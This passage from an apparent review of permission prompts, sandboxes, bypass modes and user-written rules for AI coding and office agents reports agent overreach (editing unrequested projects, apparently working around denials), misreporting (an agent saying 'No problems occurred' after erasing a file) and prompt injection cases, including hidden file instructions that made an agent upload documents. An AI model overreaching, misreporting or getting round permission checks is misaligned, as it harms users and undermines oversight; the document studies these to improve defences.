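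Even so, these biases would have to be very large to reverse the result. If developers working on their own projects caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the reviewer's rate. Ordinary approval prompts therefore seem to be a weak defence against a rare dangerous command, even though 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a particular developer would catch one.

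The experiment provides much less evidence about people who review carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, describes switching to the automated reviewer as "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic's August announcement still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Real sessions and outside criticism

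Anthropic also studied real work, where the stakes aren't artificial. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how much harm the agent caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

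This comparison has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode. If they kept manual approval for riskier projects, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods worked equally well. The figures also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged attempts that the automated reviewer had already blocked, those harmless sessions would have lowered the reviewer's percentage of harmful sessions.

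No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a related study, compares human approval of each action, automated review and rules that users write themselves. It also measures whether the agent could complete the actions its task required, which is some of the information missing from Anthropic's test.

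The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate tests against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

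Willison gave the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running its tests. The download tool is malicious and steals the user's data. He couldn't see how an automated reviewer would catch this. A person would have the same difficulty, because the approval prompt would show what looks like an ordinary setup command.

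## What users understand when an agent asks for permission

A malicious setup command could fool even a user who reads every approval prompt to the end, because a prompt can leave out facts that the decision depends on. Users also tend to pay less attention as prompts pile up, and some skip checks on purpose. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Showing fewer prompts might reduce inattention, but the prompts would still need to include the missing facts.

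### One command with two possible effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of missing facts. A user asks a coding agent to remove the files left over from earlier builds and recompile the program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". The "make" program follows recipes stored in a project file called a Makefile. The first half of the command runs the recipe named "clean", and the second half rebuilds the program.

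When a permission prompt shows only the command `make clean`, the user can't tell what it will delete. Depending on the project, it could delete a folder of build files that the next build will recreate, or the source code and version history. The user could open the Makefile and read the recipe, but that takes time and skill, and it wouldn't help much if the recipe started a compiled program, which people can't easily read.

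An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, so its mistakes can show how much missing information contributes to bad approval decisions. In one study, researchers wrote 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool the agent had to run would secretly delete or overwrite a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When a model reviewed commands using only the conversation, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The researchers then ran each command in a sandbox and gave the same model a short report of what the command had done. Harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. Without the report, the model had been strict enough but couldn't tell the dangerous tasks from their safe twins.

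How a command looks is a poor guide to what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a permission prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showing a dense script several lines long that only replaces one word in a text file. The much shorter "python3 setup.py" seems routine, but it runs whatever code that file contains.

The table rewrites the "make" prompt for both projects, with invented file counts.

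| | Harmless project | Harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| Your request | Remove old build files and compile again | Remove old build files and compile again |
| Command | make clean && make | make clean && make |
| Effect | Deletes the build folder, then creates it again | Deletes the source code and version history, so the rebuild fails |
| Scope | 40 files, all made by earlier builds | All 212 source files in this project |
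| Destination | Nothing leaves this computer | Nothing leaves this computer |
| Can you undo it? | Yes, by building again | No backup found |

A user who knows nothing about Makefiles could now reject the second request. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises people to ask much the same questions before approving a command they didn't write, including which files or accounts it touches and whether they can reverse it. With an ordinary prompt, users have to find the answers themselves. On some prompts, Claude Code offers a keyboard shortcut that explains the command and its risk without running it.

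This kind of explanation is a prediction, which may not be enough. When the model in *Shall We Approve?* received predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. A warning that a command "may delete files" could apply to either project in the table. A trial run is more reliable, but it only shows effects inside the sandbox. An agent can't do a trial run of sending an email, so the prompt for that action should show the recipient and the full message, and warn that the user may be unable to recall it.

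A permission prompt should state on a separate line whether the user can undo the action, because the wording of a command rarely makes this clear. Of the incidents with a known outcome in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts include the recovery method, if there is one, and a stronger warning when recovery would be difficult.

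### What practitioners see and how they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, who understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as changed files, logs and displayed reasoning. They were less sure how an agent chose its actions, when it would ask permission, or what happened to their data. Helper agents running in parallel were especially hard to follow.

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. But 62.6% of the respondents also doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. Many of those who reported full understanding may have meant that they understood the agent's output, which is easier to inspect than its actions. To check an agent's work, 73.9% of respondents reviewed the changes and 67.0% read logs or reasoning. Much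 of that evidence exists only after the agent has acted, so it can't inform the decision to approve the action.

The survey's permission questions went to 107 people who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skimmed them. 31.8% looked mainly at which file the request named, and 25.2% mainly at the command or title. 20.6% said they approved by default. Checking the file name or command is a reasonable way to save time, but it wouldn't distinguish the two "make" requests.

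The next table shows what affected their decisions.

| Response | Type of request or situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | Agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
| | Respondent trusts the tool or vendor | 57.0% |
| Check more carefully | Writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges | 76.6% |
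| | Unexpected request | 63.6% |
| Less likely to allow | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | Request doesn't match the task | 67.3% |
| Never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

Almost everyone was more comfortable with read-only access, yet most would never let an agent see sensitive data. These preferences are consistent if people think of ordinary project files when they see "read-only". But opening a file of passwords is also read-only, and an agent that has read a password may later reveal it. A prompt labeled only "read-only" could therefore reassure people about a request they would want to refuse. The prompt should specify the data and where it could go.

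These answers describe what people say they would do, and the respondents were volunteers recruited through contacts and social media. People may be less strict in practice, judging by Wu and colleagues' figures on access to passwords.

In a survey of developers, those who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved sensitive actions without close review. This was true of four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to personal data. Diffs may help by giving people something specific to check, but careful people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

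Giving users more information doesn't always help them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. But 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much text. So a prompt should state the action's effect first and leave the details for anyone who wants to open them.

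### What an agent may do and what the user meant

An agent's permissions usually allow much more than the user has asked for, so the agent can make changes the user didn't request without exceeding its permissions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document without being asked.

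A prompt can make this kind of overreach easier to see by showing the request next to the proposed effect, as in the "make" example. Two-thirds of the survey respondents were less willing to allow an action that didn't match the task, but users can judge the match only if they know what the action will do.

It can be unclear whether a denial rules out one action or a whole approach, and this causes trouble in practice. One interviewee denied several of Codex's requests during a debugging session. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. A tool could let users specify which kind of denial they mean. It could also mention the earlier denial in its next prompt, so that the user could check whether the new method respected it.

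### Harmless steps that add up to a forbidden result

A permission prompt can describe the next action accurately and still omit the reason to refuse it. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an auditor should receive only summary totals. Reading the invoices, writing a report and sending it are all normal parts of the job, so a check that considers each step separately would allow them all. To see that the report contains forbidden invoice rows, the user must connect the original instruction, the source of the report's contents and the recipient, but an ordinary prompt shows only the recipient.

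Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes the connection for the user. One program records what each tool actually did, without relying on the agent's description. Another tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, so the report keeps a link to the raw invoices. When the agent asks to send the report, the screen shows:

- the user's original instruction, word for word
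- the exact tool, file and recipient
- a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
- links to the recorded events behind that sentence

The screen doesn't say whether the action breaks the instruction, so the user still has to judge.

Besides the conventional prompt and this screen, the experiment with 80 volunteers tested two designs in between.

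| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

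Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Adding the action's details, the instruction and the log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Stating the combined effect reduced them by another 8.3 points, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for showing the relevant facts than for this arrangement of them, though the arrangement did seem to save about five seconds per decision.

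When a violation depended on a chain of steps, the screen worked no better than the full log. Each group approved 7 of 30 such requests. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The screen also depends on an accurate record of events. In a separate test without human participants, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. When it had only part of the record, it detected 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 86.2% when it had the full record. A company whose agents use many outside services may have similar gaps in its records. Hossain and colleagues want the screen to show when evidence is missing, because a confident summary that leaves out a violation could make people less careful.

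*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study at Microsoft, suggests that this risk is real. The study tested a redesigned display for checking an agent's finished answers, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

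Hossain and colleagues found that users' confidence matched their accuracy better with the team's screen than with the simpler ones. The summaries on that screen were all correct, so the experiment didn't test whether people would notice a wrong one. The team says this needs to be studied next.

### Whether people notice a misleading agent

A permission prompt is less trustworthy if the agent writes the explanation, because someone may have manipulated the agent. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice this manipulation. The researchers recruited 303 people online, about half of whom used AI every day, and had each complete three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email or comparing travel options. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent so that it gave misleading results or did something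 the participant hadn't asked for. They didn't tell participants in advance that the study was about security.

Each participant received one of three warnings. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. The rate was 8.6% with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the task when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% with the opening notice and 17.2% with the alert could say what was wrong.

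The alert helped most when the result was easy to check. For a web search task, noticing rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert, and for a cover letter it rose from 6.3% to 40%. For travel options it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and for email from 9.3% to 15%. At most a few dozen people saw the alert in each task, but the pattern makes sense. Even after an interruption gets someone's attention, they still need an easy way to find out what is wrong.

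Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants felt able to spot problems with AI, but the more confident ones noticed deception about as often as the rest. Among people who noticed no deception, those who had seen the reminders or alerts often trusted agents more afterwards. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People who treat a warning as proof that the product is protecting them may do less checking themselves.

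Most participants missed the deception by every count in *Are You Sure?*, but the exact rates are uncertain. The paper's methods describe three groups of about 100 people, while its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed a problem. That is higher than the rate for any group, so the group rates may refer to tasks rather than people. The study had no group without a warning and didn't measure how people would respond to false alarms.

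The findings are a reason not to rely solely on an agent to describe its own actions in a prompt, although participants were using the agent's results rather than answering approval prompts. Even an agent that nobody has manipulated can be wrong about what it did. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the incidents where its reaction was known, and one agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The effect, scope and destination in a prompt should therefore come from software that observes the tools directly. Approval also protects the user only if the software then carries out the same action that the prompt showed.

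## Turning prompts off with bypass modes and broad rules

Even a well-designed approval prompt can't help a user who has turned prompts off. Claude Code users can do this in three ordinary ways, and other coding agents have similar settings.

The mildest option appears on the prompt itself. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests with the command "npm test", the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule also covers test commands with extra options. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule applies to all future sessions in that project.

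Users can also write their own allow-rules. For git, a program that tracks versions of files, the rule "git log *" allows only commands that display a project's history, while "git *" allows every git command. A rule can also allow every shell command, meaning any typed instruction to the operating system.

Bypass mode removes nearly all prompts. The first time a user starts it, Claude Code shows a dialog for accepting responsibility for what the agent does, but not in later sessions. Anthropic keeps a few protections in this mode. Rules that forbid an action still apply, and Claude Code still prompts the user before running a command that it recognises as deleting their home folder, unless they have turned that check off too.

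### Why permission to run Python is so broad

A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" is broad, even though it names a single program, because Python runs whatever code a coding agent writes. An agent with this permission can write a script that deletes a folder or uploads a file, then run it without asking.

| Allowed commands | What the user may expect | What else the rule allows |
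|---|---|---|
| npm test | Running the project's tests | Anything in the project's test script, which the agent may be able to edit |
| git * | Saving and comparing versions | Discarding recent changes, or starting another program through one of git's options |
| python * | Running the project's own scripts | Nearly anything the user's account can do |
| Every shell command | Fewer interruptions | Nearly anything the user's account can do |

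A rule that allows Python commands can also let the agent bypass other rules. Suppose a user has forbidden Claude Code to read a file of passwords. That rule covers the agent's own file tools and common file commands, but not a Python script that opens the file itself, because Claude Code checks the text of the command rather than what the script does. A sandbox can stop the script from reading the file because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits while the script runs.

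### How many users have removed prompts

Anthropic published these figures on Claude Code for June 2026, two months before it made the automated reviewer the default.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had created an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Had a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Had a rule nearly as broad, such as one for any Python program | 43% |
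| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |

Anthropic doesn't state whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of users had a rule that allowed almost anything, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of those who had created a rule, the figure is about 24% of users. In either case, the users with these broad rules had given up most of the protection that prompts offer against a dangerous command.

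The 62% figure is less informative because it combines people who bypassed all prompts with people who once clicked "don't ask again" for something like a test command. The 25% figure counts sessions rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with checks turned off. The paper gives no percentages. OpenAI's staff presumably know agents better than most users do, so inexperience is unlikely to be the main reason for these rules.

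### Why people turn prompts off

Companies often present these habits as a symptom of approval fatigue, but at least four other explanations are plausible. Each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Earned trust | Users remove prompts after a run of good work and keep them for unfamiliar tasks |
| Fatigue | Users remove prompts after sessions with a lot of them, whatever the agent's record |
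| Poor defaults | Fewer users remove prompts once the product stops asking about harmless actions |
| Deadlines | Users remove prompts for urgent or overnight work and restore them later |
| A reasonable choice inside a sandbox | Most sessions without prompts run in an isolated environment |

Fatigue and poor defaults are the best-supported explanations for why users turn prompts off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. In an illustrative OpenAI sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 would have triggered a prompt in manual mode, and an automated reviewer rejected only 7 of those. If the reviewer was right, a user would have answered about 100 prompts for each one worth refusing. Trębacz and colleagues write that many such prompts concern routine network requests or simple Python scripts.

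The way permission rules work also encourages users to set broad ones. An agent may write a new script every few minutes, and a rule that allows one script doesn't cover the next. A user who wants to stop these prompts has little choice but to allow every Python command, even if they would have preferred a narrower rule.

People probably also turn prompts off because they trust the agent. Salerno and colleagues found that some practitioners gave agents blanket approval but kept certain tools, passwords or sensitive code off-limits. Someone who only wanted to stop the interruptions would have less reason to make these exceptions. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but this could reflect trust or fatigue, since both can grow with use.

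There is less evidence on deadlines. People who run agents overnight have an obvious reason to remove prompts even if they aren't tired or in a hurry. Anthropic's figures don't separate overnight runs from other work.

Lack of concern is a poor explanation for why people turn prompts off. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers were very or extremely concerned about agents having excessive permissions. For six of seven types of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved without close review more often than other developers did. These answers are about careless approval rather than disabled prompts, but they suggest that people who know the stakes are high still look for ways to get through prompts quickly.

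Some people remove prompts because they have added another protection. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes settings for Claude Code that allow every shell command but also turn on the sandbox and block the agent from accessing the web or reading stored login keys. Counting broad rules would group this research team with people who have no protection. Similarly, Docker's sandbox runs Cursor's coding agent without approval prompts by default.

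Even this careful arrangement has a weakness, because a rule that allows a command also allows it to be retried outside the sandbox if it fails inside, according to Anthropic's current sandbox guide. A rule that allows every shell command therefore lets most commands leave the sandbox without a prompt, unless the user turns off these retries. The research team hardly needed the rule, because its settings already let sandboxed commands run without a prompt.

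### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A company could test some of these explanations by randomly choosing half of its users to receive no prompts about harmless actions, then comparing how many people in each half turned on bypass mode. If far fewer did so in the half without those prompts, that would point to fatigue and poor defaults, while little difference would make trust, deadlines or sandboxing more likely. Usage records could show whether bypass sessions ran in isolation and what happened just before a user removed prompts. The company could also use a one-question survey at that moment to ask users why they removed them.

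*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using public settings files to compare projects that give agents high autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. Researchers could also use these files to check whether broad rules appear mostly in low-risk projects or alongside a sandbox. The files would not show most use of bypass mode, though, because Claude Code ignores that setting in a project's own files.

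A long record of approvals isn't enough to tell whether a broad rule is justified, because careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Users may also approve an action only because they want the task to continue. And a rule that allows Python covers every script the agent will write in future, even if the user has approved only 20.

### Narrower rules, expiry dates and administrator limits

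Products can make a narrow rule the easiest one to create. Claude Code suggests a rule for "npm test *" rather than for everything npm can do, and it offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow. If the user approves several commands joined together, it saves a separate rule for each one that needs approval. But narrow rules leave more prompts, and users can still write broad rules by hand. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company, which makes a code editor with an agent, decided against "extremely granular" rules and built a sandbox instead.

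Expiry dates could limit the damage from forgotten rules. Claude Code already ends permission to edit files when the session closes, but it keeps "don't ask again" rules for shell commands permanently. The reverse seems safer, since version control can usually restore an edited file, while a command can have effects outside the project. Ending every rule each day would bring back the repeated prompts that led people to create the rules. Removing rules unused for a month would probably cause few extra prompts, although a company should test this before relying on it.

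Claude Code also ignores some over-broad rules while its automated reviewer is on, such as those that allow any shell command or any Python program, but it keeps narrow ones. Anthropic explains that the commands most capable of causing damage would otherwise skip review. It admits that its list of over-broad rules will always be incomplete. The ignored rules take effect again when the user switches back to manual approval, perhaps months after the user has forgotten them, so a reminder at that point would be useful.

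Administrators can disable bypass mode for a whole organisation and make Claude Code ignore any rules that employees write. These limits prevent the most extreme settings but don't reduce the number of prompts. If administrators remove bypass mode and change nothing else, some employees will probably approve every prompt by reflex instead, which is harder to detect than a broad rule in a settings file.

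### What sandboxes save and what they cost

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project folder but not to most of the rest of the computer, and it blocks network connections to unapproved sites. Three companies have published figures on how sandboxing affects interruptions, in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), work by Trębacz and colleagues, and Haugland's report on Cursor, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026).

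| Product | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission prompts in Anthropic's internal use, after sandboxing | 84% fewer |
| Cursor | How often sandboxed agents stopped, compared with unsandboxed ones | 40% less often |
| Codex | Share of 10,000 actions at OpenAI that stayed inside the sandbox | 92.8% |

The gap between Claude Code and Cursor may reflect different users, tasks or ways of counting, and none of the companies describes its method in enough detail to tell which. The Codex figure isn't a before-and-after comparison, because some of the actions inside the sandbox might not have needed approval anyway.

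Reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee that people will leave the rest on. OpenAI's staff already had a sandbox when they wrote their Python rules, but the remaining prompts were still frequent enough to frustrate them. Anthropic released its sandbox in October 2025, yet a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode eight months later. Some of those sessions may have run safely in containers, which isolate a program and its files from the rest of the computer.

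People may avoid sandboxes partly because they take work to set up. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Mac users only have to turn it on, but Linux users need two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a new security profile. On Windows, it runs only inside a Linux environment, which users have to install first. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, so users may think they are protected when they aren't.

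Users also need to adjust the default limits. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* notes that sandboxed commands can still read stored login keys unless the user blocks those files. Some tools don't work inside the sandbox, and a user who exempts one gives it full access to the computer. Anthropic has called sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

Good defaults can reduce this work. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes its agent's commands and web requests by default, so users don't have to look for the protection. Clear error messages also help. Cursor's developers found that agents kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked. Haugland reports that agents recovered far more gracefully after the developers changed the messages to name the restriction that had blocked the command.

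Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, so Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode, which removes every prompt, only when the whole program runs inside a container, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) or a similar enclosure. Claude Code doesn't enforce this advice, so a user on an ordinary laptop can accept the warning and continue. Because Claude Code can detect some isolated environments, it could offer bypass mode only there. This would wrongly block people whose container it didn't detect, but an administrator could approve those cases.

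People who don't write software need the boundary in place before they start, because they can't be expected to judge shell commands. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, around a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user selects. In the first version, the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent out of it and left only code execution inside. The boundary also had a gap similar to the one in a Python rule, because Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's servers. Outside researchers showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the user's session credentials.

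## Standing rules and learned preferences

People who write broad rules to avoid approval prompts usually write them about commands, whose effects are hard to foresee. A standing rule can instead cover something its author understands, such as spending money or deleting files. Software can also infer a rule from the task or from what the person allowed before. Any of these methods could reduce the number of prompts without turning them off, but only if the rules cover enough decisions and get them right.

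### From a user's choice to an enforced rule

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compare 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers, and five commercial agents. They divide permission handling into three steps, in which the user specifies a policy, software derives an internal rule from it, and a mechanism enforces that rule when the agent acts.

Suppose a user types "only email people at my company". A model might turn this into a rule containing the company's email domain, and ordinary code could then check every recipient's address against it. If the model picked the wrong domain, the agent can email the wrong people even if the user's sentence is clear and the code works correctly.

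The table shows how many proposals used each option. Some used more than one.

| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Specify | Plain language (6); a fixed list such as "always", "once" or "never" (5); labels marking data as private or public (3); structured rules (2); program code (1); no input from the user (5) |
| Derive | Use the user's choice exactly (9); a model predicts the rule from the task or past choices (7); a model translates the user's words (4); ordinary software translates the user's choice (2); no internal rule (1) |
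| Enforce | Ordinary code (12); a model judges compliance (3); a model writes new checking code for each task (3); the user decides each case (3); other methods (3) |

The five proposals that take no input predict the rule from the task. For example, a model might infer from a request to book a flight that the agent needs the user's calendar but not their bank records. This saves effort, but users can't correct a rule they never see. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that adds a review step. The user can ask in ordinary words for the agent to see July's calendar, or let a model infer this from the task, and can then edit the permission before adding it. If the system later denies an access, it shows which part of the permission is missing, so the user can add only that part.

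### What the proposals and products lack

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the proposals: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Every proposal addressed at least one of these, but none achieved all three. Eleven defined their rules formally, yet none proved that the code enforcing the rules was correct. Six didn't specify a threat. Most of the others assumed an agent that makes mistakes or follows hidden instructions, and only one addressed the possible need to protect users from the agent's provider.

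The most serious gap for users is probably that they can't easily change their minds. Only six proposals clearly let people change or withdraw a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others updated their rules whenever the user allowed or denied something, with no way to prevent or reverse the update. Even when users can revoke a permission, doing so may not end the agent's access. For example, a user of AC4A might let an agent see October's calendar and later allow the whole year. Removing one permission may leave October visible under the other, and the user must notice the overlap.

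Commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions, but they tended to make users choose between frequent prompts and relying on a model's judgment, which users could barely inspect. Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval each time an action needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely.

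Some settings didn't do what their labels suggested. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users couldn't ensure that they would be asked every time. In Claude Cowork, new sessions started without earlier folder permissions, but reopened sessions kept theirs. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw those permissions inside the app. These products change quickly, so the companies may have fixed such problems since.

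### Four rules for a simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether people are safer with rules they set themselves. The analysis covers 113 US adults who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required eleven of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

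One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 had an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Unlike reviewers in real products, which can block actions, it never blocked any.

Before the day began, the remaining 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

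| Average result | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setup | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The people who approved every action completed 94.1% of the required actions, and those with automated review completed 96.9%. Completion was also high in the rules group, although "never" rules blocked 11 of that group's 385 required actions.

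After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action. The time saved was uncertain, partly because people had to set the rules first. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since users would set the rules only once.

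### Why "ask" defeated the purpose

The rules group faced 245 overreach actions in total, seven for each person.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66, after the user refused |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A standing rule protects people from a hasty decision later only if they make the decision when they set the rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four of their rules. Most of the overreach therefore appeared as ordinary approval prompts, and participants approved two-thirds of those. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead did so because of an "allow" rule.

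Participants' earlier answers help explain why "ask" was so popular. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples in each category. For spending, one was a small fee needed to finish a task, and the other was an unrequested optional extra. In 66 cases, people in the rules group gave different answers to the two examples, so a single answer for the whole category would have been wrong for one of them. Of these cases, 53 became "ask" rules. In another 52 cases, people wanted the assistant to ask about both examples, and 51 of these became "ask" rules. Overly broad categories can therefore explain only about half of the "ask" rules, and nearly all the rest came from people who wanted to decide each time.

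That would be reasonable if people decided well when asked, but their decisions often differed from their earlier preferences. Among the overreach actions that reached a prompt, 56 matched an example for which the same person had earlier answered "never", and participants approved 24 of these.

Private information is the clearest example of "ask" letting overreach through. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with any task. But 23 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests. If all 35 participants had chosen "never" for this category, the group would have blocked about 54% of overreach overall, roughly the same as the automated-review group. Participants couldn't have known this when they set their rules, because they hadn't seen the day's actions. Yan suggests showing people examples of what each rule would cover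 and an estimate of how often "ask" would interrupt them.

It's less clear why the rules group approved so much. They allowed 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action and 46.1% in the automated-review group. Their approval rate was the highest for each of the seven actions. Part of the gap could be because "never" rules removed prompts that cautious people would have refused. But 60% of all overreach in the rules group went ahead, including automatic decisions, so this can't be the main reason. People who had chosen "ask" may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company that surveyed its users about their sense of control wouldn't have discovered the problem.

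### How far the result extends

The simulated assistant couldn't spend participants' money or read their real messages, which may have made all three groups more willing to approve its actions. Overreach can also be welcome. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm their flight said yes, as did more than 80% of each of the other two groups. Some of these people may have liked the idea once the assistant suggested it.

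Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone. These later recruits made up 19 of the 35 people in the rules group's final analysis, and they might have differed from the others. They didn't create the difference between the groups, because leaving them out made the result stronger, with the rules group blocking 25.0 points less overreach than the group that approved everything. However, this left only 16 people in the rules group.

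The designs also differed in several ways at once. The automated reviewer considered each action alongside the user's task, while the rules covered four broad categories and applied regardless of the task. This set of rules worked badly in the experiment, but more precise rules might work better.

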